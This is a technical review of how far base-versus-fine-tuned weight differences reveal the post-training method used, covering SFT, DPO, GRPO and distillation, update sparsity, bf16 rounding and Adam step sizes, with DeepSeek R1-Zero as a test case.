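# Inferring post-training methods by comparing base and fine-tuned language model weights

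## What is being compared, and which training methods might have produced the difference?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set through training. They first pretrain the network on a very large text collection, which produces a base model. They then post-train it by further adjusting the same weights so that the model follows instructions, gives answers people prefer or solves problems reliably. When a developer publishes the weights from before and after post-training, anyone can subtract one set from the other to measure the difference. Inferring which training methods produced that difference is harder.

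In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, a reasoning model. The weights of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, were also public. The accompanying preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), named the training algorithm and described the rewards but omitted the learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the weights. Outsiders had to infer it until the peer-reviewed version appeared eight months later. That version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reported a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. R1-Zero is now an unusually useful test case because anyone can check a learning rate inferred from the weights against the published value.

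Most models come with less documentation. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, who counted 86.0% of R1-Zero's weights as unchanged from the base, remark that exact training configurations are "not always available" for the public models they study. Several kinds of people hold weights without the recipe:

- Auditors may want to know whether a developer's account of the training is true, or whether a model learned from a rival's outputs. DeepSeek itself reports, in the paper's supplementary information, that the web pages used to pretrain its base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, though it says it did not add synthetic data on purpose.
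- Competitors want to reproduce a good result without paying for the failed attempts.
- Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, want to know what each method does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), for example, compares one supervised and one reinforcement-learned model with the base model they share.
- Everyone else who downloads a model is in the same position. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

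### The usual stages

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of ordinary text, and each error slightly changes its weights. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training takes much less computation. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) lists 3,640 units of computation for pretraining in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning.

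Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning first, then preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, went through all three, and its developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage. R1-Zero's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

### What each method optimises

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer.

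**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** raises the probability of every token in answers that someone wrote in advance:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ and widens the gap between their probabilities, measured from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

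$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference is normally the model at the start of DPO, so at the first step both ratios equal one and the bracketed term is zero. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

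**Reinforcement learning from a reward model** has the model write its own answers and pushes up the score $R$ that a second network gives them, with a penalty for drifting from the reference:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would rank higher. They then update the language model, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

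**Reasoning reinforcement learning (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

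Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\rho_i$ is its current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip limits how much the objective can gain from a large change in that ratio. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, DeepSeek's group size, and four earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't contribute to the update.

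**Distillation** trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities $\pi_T$ for the next token $v$:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n}\sum_{v} \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<n})}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the model that generates the text, not the ratio in GRPO. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, let either the teacher or the student generate the text, and the teacher scores the tokens in both cases. They also swap the two distributions inside the KL divergence (the formula above is the "forward" version), which changes how the loss penalizes the student's errors.

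Distillation and SFT can have the same objective. If the developer keeps only the text the teacher writes, not the probabilities, each token is a single sample from $\pi_T$. The teacher's part of the logarithm does not depend on the student's weights, so the remaining loss is exactly the SFT loss. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models this way, using SFT on about 800,000 examples. In such a case, the two methods differ only in where the text came from, so no inspection of the weights could tell them apart by the form of the objective.

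The five methods differ mainly in who writes the training text and what signal scores it.

| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, in advance | Nothing; every given answer counts as correct |
| DPO | People or models, in advance | A label for the better of two answers |
| Reward-model RL | The model in training | A network that predicts human rankings |
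| RLVR with GRPO | The model in training | An automatic check of correctness |
| Distillation | Teacher or student | The teacher's token probabilities, if kept |

Researchers call training on-policy when the model being trained has just written the text it trains on. Papers don't always label methods this way. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as a reinforcement learning algorithm, although their own table marks it as not on-policy, so their claims about "RL" also cover preference optimisation. A typical comparison of SFT with RLVR changes both columns of the table at once, and usually the learning rate too.

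### Subtracting the weights

A model keeps most of its weights in matrices. The studies that matter here mostly look at seven per layer: four in the attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and three in the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. For each matrix the weight update is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

Its raw size means little without the size of the matrix it changed, so the usual summary is the relative size $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W_{\text{before}}\|_F$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take

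$$W_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.03 & 0.04 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0.04 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original has norm $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and the update has norm $\sqrt{0.0009+0.0016} = 0.05$, so the relative size is 1%.

Other definitions give different numbers for the same update. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divides the sum of the absolute weight differences by the sum of the absolute weights of both models. On the example, that gives 0.07 / 14.07, or about 0.5%, which is half the Frobenius figure, largely because the denominator counts the weights twice. By this measure, the change in Qwen2.5-32B was 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after SFT. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B it was 0.00136 and 0.00944. SFT therefore moved the weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement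 learning in the first model and 7 times as much in the second. The ratio differs so much between the two models that it is a poor basis for a rule about methods. The size of the change alone also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate or the length of training.

### Learning rate, storage and directions

Each training step computes which way every weight should move, and the learning rate sets how far. With Adam-type optimisers, which these studies commonly use, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Developers choose the rate to suit the method. DeepSeek used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for R1-Zero, but it started SFT on the same base model at 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 17 times higher, and started its distilled models at between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴. A larger update in an SFT model may therefore be due to a higher learning rate.

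The storage format also affects the comparison. Most developers release weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant bits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, some twenty times R1-Zero's learning rate, so a small change can disappear when the developer saves the model. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights while it runs, as in all the experiments in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), but developers seldom release that copy.

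Size also leaves out the shape of an update. A matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into separate routes from one input direction to one output direction:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Route $i$ reads the input along $v_i$, writes the output along $u_i$ and has strength $s_i$, its singular value. The update in the example has a single route, which reads along (0.6, 0.8), writes along (1, 0) and has strength 0.05. It maps an input along (0.8, −0.6) to zero. An update with 0.03 and 0.04 on the diagonal changes the same number of weights and has the same norm, 0.05, but it has two routes, with strengths 0.04 and 0.03. The squared strengths always add up to the squared norm, so a route's share of an update is its squared strength divided by the squared norm.

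### One stage or several

A weight update covers everything that happened between the two checkpoints. If a developer ran SFT and then reinforcement learning, the difference between the final model and the base is a sum:

$$W_{\text{RL}} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_{\text{SFT}} - W_{\text{base}}) + (W_{\text{RL}} - W_{\text{SFT}})$$

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured how much each training stage changed the weights of public models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. The change from reinforcement learning was only 0.4% to 17% as large as the total change from base to final model. Comparing only the base and final models therefore mostly measures the effect of SFT, even if the developer advertises the final model as a reinforcement learning model.

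The weight difference between a model and its base may not cover every stage of the model's training. DeepSeek-R1's pipeline ran SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again and reinforcement learning again, but the second SFT stage restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its data included about 600,000 reasoning examples sampled from the earlier reinforcement-learned checkpoint. Subtracting the base from R1 therefore captures only the last two stages, and the first round of reinforcement learning affected R1 only through the text it produced. The last stage also mixed methods, adding rewards from a reward model to the automatic checks for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. R1-Zero is a much cleaner comparison because a single stage separates it from its base.

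A model labeled "base" on a download page may also not be the one that fine-tuning started from. DeepSeek built its 70-billion-weight distilled model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so subtracting a purely pretrained Llama would mix Meta's post-training with DeepSeek's. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that the cosine between OLMo 2 1B's released SFT checkpoint and its main released base model was 0.00, where 1 means two sets of weights point the same way and about 0 means they are unrelated. The SFT checkpoint instead had a cosine of 0.995 with the end of a separate mid-training run that the developers had published as a side branch. The mismatch would have been easy to miss, because the difference between the unrelated models was concentrated in a few directions almost as much as the real update was.

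The relative size of the difference would have revealed this. For two matrices with equal norms and cosine similarity $c$, it is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, which is about 10% at a cosine of 0.995 and 141% at zero.

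## Does reinforcement learning change only a small part of the weights?

The relative size of an update does not show whether training moved every weight a little or a few weights a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore counted the weights that changed. For a model with $n$ weights, $\theta^0$ before a training stage and $\theta^1$ after it, they define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

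where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. In the two-by-two example above, two of the four weights changed, so the sparsity is 50%. Sparsity here describes the update. The model itself can still have billions of nonzero weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵, to allow for the limited precision of bf16. They applied this test to pairs of checkpoints that other developers had released, one from before a training stage and one from after. The table gives their results and a second count from their appendix that uses a much stricter tolerance. KTO, SimPO and ORPO are variants of preference optimisation, and PRIME is a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps.

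| Method | Model after training | Unchanged (%), tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged (%), tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2 | – |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (beta) | 76.9 | 73.2 |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0 | 75.3 |
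| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0 | – |

At the looser tolerance, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. The paper's main table lists the SimPO model at 86.5%, but its appendix gives that figure for a sibling model and 76.4% for this one. The appendix also includes a second ORPO model at 53.2%, well below the 68.5–96.0% range.

SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in the three models measured, Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and Eurus-2 7B. In Tulu 3 8B, SFT left 6.8% of the weights unchanged, and the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% unchanged.

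### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered to the training at all:

1. They fine-tuned every weight of a model in the usual way.
2. They marked each weight that had changed.
3. They went back to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every unmarked weight.

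They did this once with DPO on Tulu 3 8B and once with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights equal in the two trained models, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Test score after training all weights | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Test score after training only the marked weights | 41.9 | 72.2 |

The DPO score averages five tests of reasoning, science and mathematics, and the PRIME score is accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The restricted run did as well or better on every test. The paper gives no error bars, and the 2.4-point gain on MATH500 is 12 problems, so the safer conclusion is that the restricted run did no worse.

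The agreement between the weights is inflated because every unmarked weight matches automatically. The first run left it where it started, and the second run froze it there. If these runs were about as sparse as the released Tulu and Eurus-2 models, unmarked weights account for 81 of the 94 percentage points of agreement for DPO and 77 of the 90.5 for PRIME. Roughly 68% and 59% of the trained weights would then match to within 10⁻⁵ across the two runs.

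Mukherjee and colleagues also report 100% agreement at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but both runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A weight would need about 200 full-size steps in one direction to move that far, so the untrained starting model might have passed the same test.

The experiment also lacked a control that trained an equally large set of randomly chosen weights. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, ran a version of that test with RLVR, drawing 20 random sets of 1% of the weights and training only one set in each run. Nearly all the runs matched or beat full fine-tuning on school and competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and on an alphabetical sorting task with a smaller model. Any two sets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance.

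Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, got a different result. Before training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they ranked its weights by how strongly each one affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. Training only the top 5% produced 98.8% of the improvement from training all the weights, and training only the top 0.1% produced 85.2%. Training random sets of the same size worked substantially worse.

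The two studies used different models and training set-ups, and neither establishes why their results disagree. The reason may be that a small random set of weights needs larger or more training steps, since each weight has to move further to produce the same effect. Either way, a model can learn by changing many different small sets of weights. The retraining test shows that changing the weights it used was enough to learn the task, but not that the model needed those particular ones.

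*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) doesn't count as separate evidence from Mukherjee and colleagues' work. It reports the same retraining test with the same scores to the decimal place, including all five difficulty levels of the mathematics test. Independent training runs would not agree that closely. Some of its sparsity figures also match Mukherjee and colleagues' numbers but are listed for different models. For example, they measured 95.2% for Tulu 3 70B, and Balashov lists that figure for Eurus-2 7B.

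### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

The tolerance is 10⁻⁵ for every weight, but the gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the weight's size. Near 0.01 the gap is wider than 10⁻⁵, so the test detects any change in the stored value. Below about 0.002 the gap is smaller than 10⁻⁵, so a weight can move to a neighbouring value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ counts as unchanged although about 134 bf16 steps separate the two values.

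Zhu and colleagues say that a fixed tolerance can err in either direction. Their example of overcounting changes is 1024.001 and 1024.002, which both become 1024 in bf16. This can't happen when both files already hold bf16 numbers, because identical stored values differ by exactly zero. For the checkpoints here, the tolerance can only make an update look sparser than it is.

The stricter column in the first table uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is almost an exact test because it can miss changes only in weights smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁶. At this tolerance, the share of weights counted as changed rises from 4% to 28% for the Eurus KTO model but barely moves for DeepSeekMath. The largest drops in sparsity, 28 to 30 points, all occurred in models built on Mistral 7B, so the effect of the tolerance probably depends on the base model as well as the training.

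Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3} \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 2⁻⁸, or about 0.39%, of the larger one. A difference of 0.1% or less is therefore possible only if the values are identical, and the rule amounts to asking whether the file holds the same bits before and after training. Their results, by starting model, are:

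| Starting model | Unchanged after SFT (%) | Unchanged after RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | – | 36.3, 38.4, 45.5, 52.5, 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6 | 79.7, 79.9 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | – | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 91.7 |

RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The contrast still holds under the better measure, but the RLVR range extends much lower than the one Mukherjee and colleagues reported. The two lowest RLVR figures are for NV-ProRL and its successor. The developers trained NV-ProRL for more than 3,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles.

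These are mostly newer models than the ones Mukherjee and colleagues studied, so the lower figures could reflect either the models or the measure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, help to separate the two because they applied the fixed 10⁻⁵ tolerance to some of the same checkpoints. They found 77.4% unchanged for DeepScaleR-1.5B, where Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%, and 70.3% for DeepCoder-1.5B, where Zhu and colleagues found 45.5%. On these two models the tolerance alone adds about 24 points. (One row in the two tables is identical, 2.8% for the distilled Qwen 1.5B. Wu and colleagues may have copied it.)

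Zhu and colleagues did not remeasure R1-Zero, so its 86.0% is an upper limit on the share of stored values that stayed identical.

### The study that found 98% of weights changed

In December 2025, Bai, Sun and colleagues reported in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* that post-training changes almost all of a model's weights. They compared three post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B with the base model. The share of weights changed was 97.83% after SFT on short answers, 97.80% after SFT on long reasoning and 97.81% after reinforcement learning. They concluded that SFT and reinforcement learning alter a similar share of the weights and that differences in behaviour come from the training objective.

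Both studies almost certainly examined the same models. Bai and colleagues used the Qwen3-14B checkpoints that Huan and colleagues released in 2025. Zhu and colleagues credit the same work for their Qwen3-14B comparison and list the checkpoints as UniReason-Qwen3-14B. In the model trained with reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% of weights unchanged, while Bai and colleagues found about 2% unchanged.

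A difference in threshold can't explain this. Zhu and colleagues' rule already counts every change that a bf16 file can record, so no other threshold could find more in the same files.

Precision could explain the percentages. Bai and colleagues do not state the number format they used. If the files held 32-bit numbers, an exact comparison would detect tiny changes that disappear in bf16, and nearly every weight might count as changed. But precision would not explain the other figures in their table:

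- The total size of the change is almost the same for reinforcement learning (29,134) and for SFT on long reasoning (29,034). The recipe they describe used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, which is 50 times higher.
- Exactly 55.23% of the weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, changed in all three models. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these layers hardly change at all in reinforcement learning.
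- The largest single change has a "magnitude" of 1,556 after reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues do not define the term, but if it is a Frobenius norm, the figure is impossible for this recipe. Even if each of the 140 training steps made four full-size updates in the same direction, no weight would move more than about 0.00056. The norm of the change to the whole model, about 14.8 billion weights, would then be at most about 68.

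The three comparisons therefore seem to share a large difference that did not come from the training under study. It most likely came from the model that Bai and colleagues subtracted. They list both Qwen3-14B-Base and the already post-trained Qwen3-14B-Instruct as baselines. If they subtracted the Instruct model from checkpoints that started from Base, each result would consist mostly of Alibaba's own post-training, and all three would look alike. Altaf found the same kind of mismatch with OLMo 2.

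This explanation is an inference, which anyone with the files could check quickly by repeating the subtraction against each candidate. Until someone does, the 98% figure is weak evidence against the sparsity result. The paper's count of changed weights, 1.44 × 10⁹, is also about a tenth of 98% of a 14-billion-weight model, probably because of an error in the exponent.

### Can the share of unchanged weights identify the method?

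In Zhu and colleagues' table, every RLVR model has a larger share of unchanged weights (at least 36.3%) than every SFT model (at most 18.8%). A threshold between these values might distinguish the two methods, but the table includes only three SFT models.

Wu and colleagues measured more models and found that the results for SFT and reinforcement learning overlap. Training left 60.4% of the weights unchanged in an SFT model called MiniMath, but only 46.5% in a reinforcement-learned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those two models started from different bases. Among models with the same base, every reinforcement-learned model in their table had a larger share of unchanged weights than every SFT model. This measure should therefore be used only to compare models with the same base.

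Even that rule has exceptions. Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only the model's own correct answers. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, more than in any of the reinforcement-learned models that Wu and colleagues measured from the same base (46.5% to 85.7%). Conversely, DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged, which is typical of SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the share of unchanged weights depends more on how closely the training text matches the model's own output than on the algorithm. If so, a high share suggests that the model trained on text to which it assigned high probability, which is true of RLVR but also of some SFT.

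Learning rate could also explain the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-14B pair is the closest to a controlled comparison in these studies, because both models started from the same base and reached similar mathematics scores. But if Huan and colleagues used the recipe that Bai and colleagues describe, the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of stored weights stay the same in a single GRPO step. They attribute this to bf16 rounding away the small steps that reinforcement learning takes. The released checkpoints can't show how much of the contrast would remain if SFT took equally small steps.

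## Why do so many weights appear unchanged?

A stored weight can appear unchanged because training didn't change it, or because the change was so small that it was lost when the weight was rounded to the file's precision. Counting unchanged weights doesn't show which of these happened.

### How far one step moves a weight

Most developers post-train with Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and a running average $v$ of their squares. At each step it changes the weight by

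$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for the first few steps, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the gradient is the same at every step, the fraction is 1 and the weight moves by $\eta$. If the gradient flips sign at every step, the gradients nearly cancel in the average, and with the usual settings the weight moves by only about 5% of $\eta$. The overall size of the gradients doesn't affect the step, because multiplying them all by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. A typical step is therefore about the size of the learning rate or smaller. A burst of large gradients after a quiet period can produce a bigger step, up to ten times $\eta$ according to Miahi and Belilovsky in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient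 Distributed RL*.

### How far a weight must move before the stored value changes

A bf16 number has 8 significant bits, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\text{gap} = 2^{\,e-7}$$

The number 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ (0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (0.0156), where adjacent bf16 values are $2^{-14}$, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, apart. The number 0.001 lies just above $2^{-10}$, where the gap is $2^{-17}$, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Software rounds to the nearest value, so a weight that starts exactly on a bf16 value must move more than half a gap before its stored value changes.

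The table applies this to two learning rates that DeepSeek used on the same base model, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and 5 × 10⁻⁵ at the start of SFT. The step counts assume that every step is full-size and in the same direction.

| Weight near | Gap between bf16 values | Movement needed | Steps needed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps needed at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 |
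| 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 82 | 5 |

At the learning rate used for reinforcement learning, one training step is too small to show up in a weight near 0.01 and almost large enough to show up in a weight near 0.001. At the learning rate used for SFT, one step is large enough to show up in both.

Miahi and Belilovsky use a simpler threshold, $|w|/256$, which equals half a gap just above each power of two and overstates it by up to a factor of two elsewhere. By this threshold, an ordinary step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ can visibly change only weights smaller in magnitude than about 0.0008, and a worst-case step only those smaller than about 0.008. Most weights in the language models they examined are larger than that.

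### Small steps add up in a 32-bit copy

If training software kept only bf16 weights, every step smaller than half a gap would be lost to rounding, and a weight that received only such steps would never change. Most training software avoids this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which the gap near 0.01 is about 10⁻⁹. It adds each step to the master copy and converts the result to bf16 whenever the model processes text.

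Suppose a weight starts at 0.0100098, the bf16 value closest to 0.01. The next bf16 value up is 0.0100708. After ten upward steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the higher-precision master copy has reached 0.0100398, but the bf16 value has not changed. The eleventh step takes the master copy past the midpoint between the two bf16 values, so the bf16 value jumps by 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. A comparison of the saved files would show no change after ten steps and almost twice the actual change after eleven.

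Sparsity per step and sparsity over a whole run are therefore different quantities. A weight that doesn't cross a rounding boundary in one step may still cross one over the run, depending on how consistently its steps point in the same direction.

Zhu and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 1,200 updates (300 training steps of four updates each) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If every update were full-size and pointed the same way, a weight would move 0.0012, enough to change the stored value of any weight smaller than 0.5. If the directions were random, the typical net movement would be about $\sqrt{1200} \approx 35$ full-size updates, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is enough to change the stored value of a weight near 0.01 but too little for most weights above 0.016. Random cancellation could therefore keep many larger weights at their original stored values for a whole run.

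### Measurements during training

Miahi and Belilovsky studied this to reduce the data sent between machines in large reinforcement learning systems. One group of machines trains the model while another generates answers with the latest weights, and sending all the weights from the first group to the second after each step is slow, so they wanted to send only the values that had changed. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights (from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families) with GRPO on competition mathematics for 400 steps, using a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and four random seeds, and compared the bf16 weights bit by bit.

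On average, about 99% of weights were unchanged at each step, and the share stayed above 98% even in the worst steps. About 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient, so the gradients themselves were not sparse. Miahi and Belilovsky had predicted from the size of the weights alone that 95–98% would stay unchanged in one step, so rounding accounts for nearly all of the per-step sparsity.

More than 98% of weights were still unchanged after eight steps. If each step had changed a different 1%, nearly 8% would have changed, so the same weights must be changing repeatedly, some of them back and forth across one boundary.

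The clearest demonstration comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, who trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model under five reinforcement learning set-ups. They recorded both the bf16 weights and the 32-bit master copy each time the training machines sent out new weights. Between 0.60% and 0.70% of the bf16 values had changed, but so had 99.4% to 99.7% of the 32-bit values. For one GRPO run they also converted the weights to other formats:

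| Format | Significant bits | Weights unchanged per synchronisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 0.5 |
| FP16 | 11 | 97.6 |
| bf16 | 8 | 99.4 |
| FP8 | 4 | 99.9 |

Every row uses the same method, data, learning rate and model. Changing only the number format raises the share of unchanged weights from almost none to almost all. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of bf16 values were unchanged at every model size they tried, from 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

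Zhu and colleagues also tested the mechanism by raising the learning rate so that steps would exceed the rounding threshold. They report that the sparsity "largely disappears", though their main text gives no figures. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who found that storing weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity without improving the model's performance.

These results weaken Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation of their own training run. From 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run, they concluded that 72% of weights were never updated, 8% had changes that cancelled out, and 20% made up the part of the model that learned. They suggested that the 72% received no gradient, but they had only the stored values, which they compared with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The direct measurements in GRPO suggest that training was moving nearly all of those weights by amounts too small to show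 up in that comparison.

Zhu and colleagues argue that limited precision alone can't explain the unchanged weights. Their training software accumulates updates in 32 bits, so small steps are not lost, and they conclude that a weight can stay unchanged over a whole run only if reinforcement learning consistently updates some weights more than others. They think it avoids the strongest directions in the base model's matrices. They are right that rounding a single step can't explain sparsity over hundreds of steps, but they don't establish that a systematic preference is necessary. Steps that randomly cancel would also leave the changes to many large weights below the threshold, so cancellation and a systematic preference could both contribute.

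### Does familiar text make updates sparse?

Mukherjee and colleagues instead think the sparsity comes mainly from training on text close to what the model would write itself. If the model already assigns an answer high probability, learning from it should require little change to the weights. Reinforcement learning always trains on such text, and preference optimisation often does, because developers usually run SFT on similar data beforehand.

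The main evidence is that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO without earlier SFT on similar data left only about 7% unchanged. A published model trained with RAFT++, which repeats that kind of SFT several times on fresh answers, had 69.4% of its weights unchanged.

They also ruled out several other explanations. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of weights unchanged with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model and 68.8% without one. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever it exceeds a set size, also made little difference, as expected, because Adam largely cancels changes in overall gradient scale.

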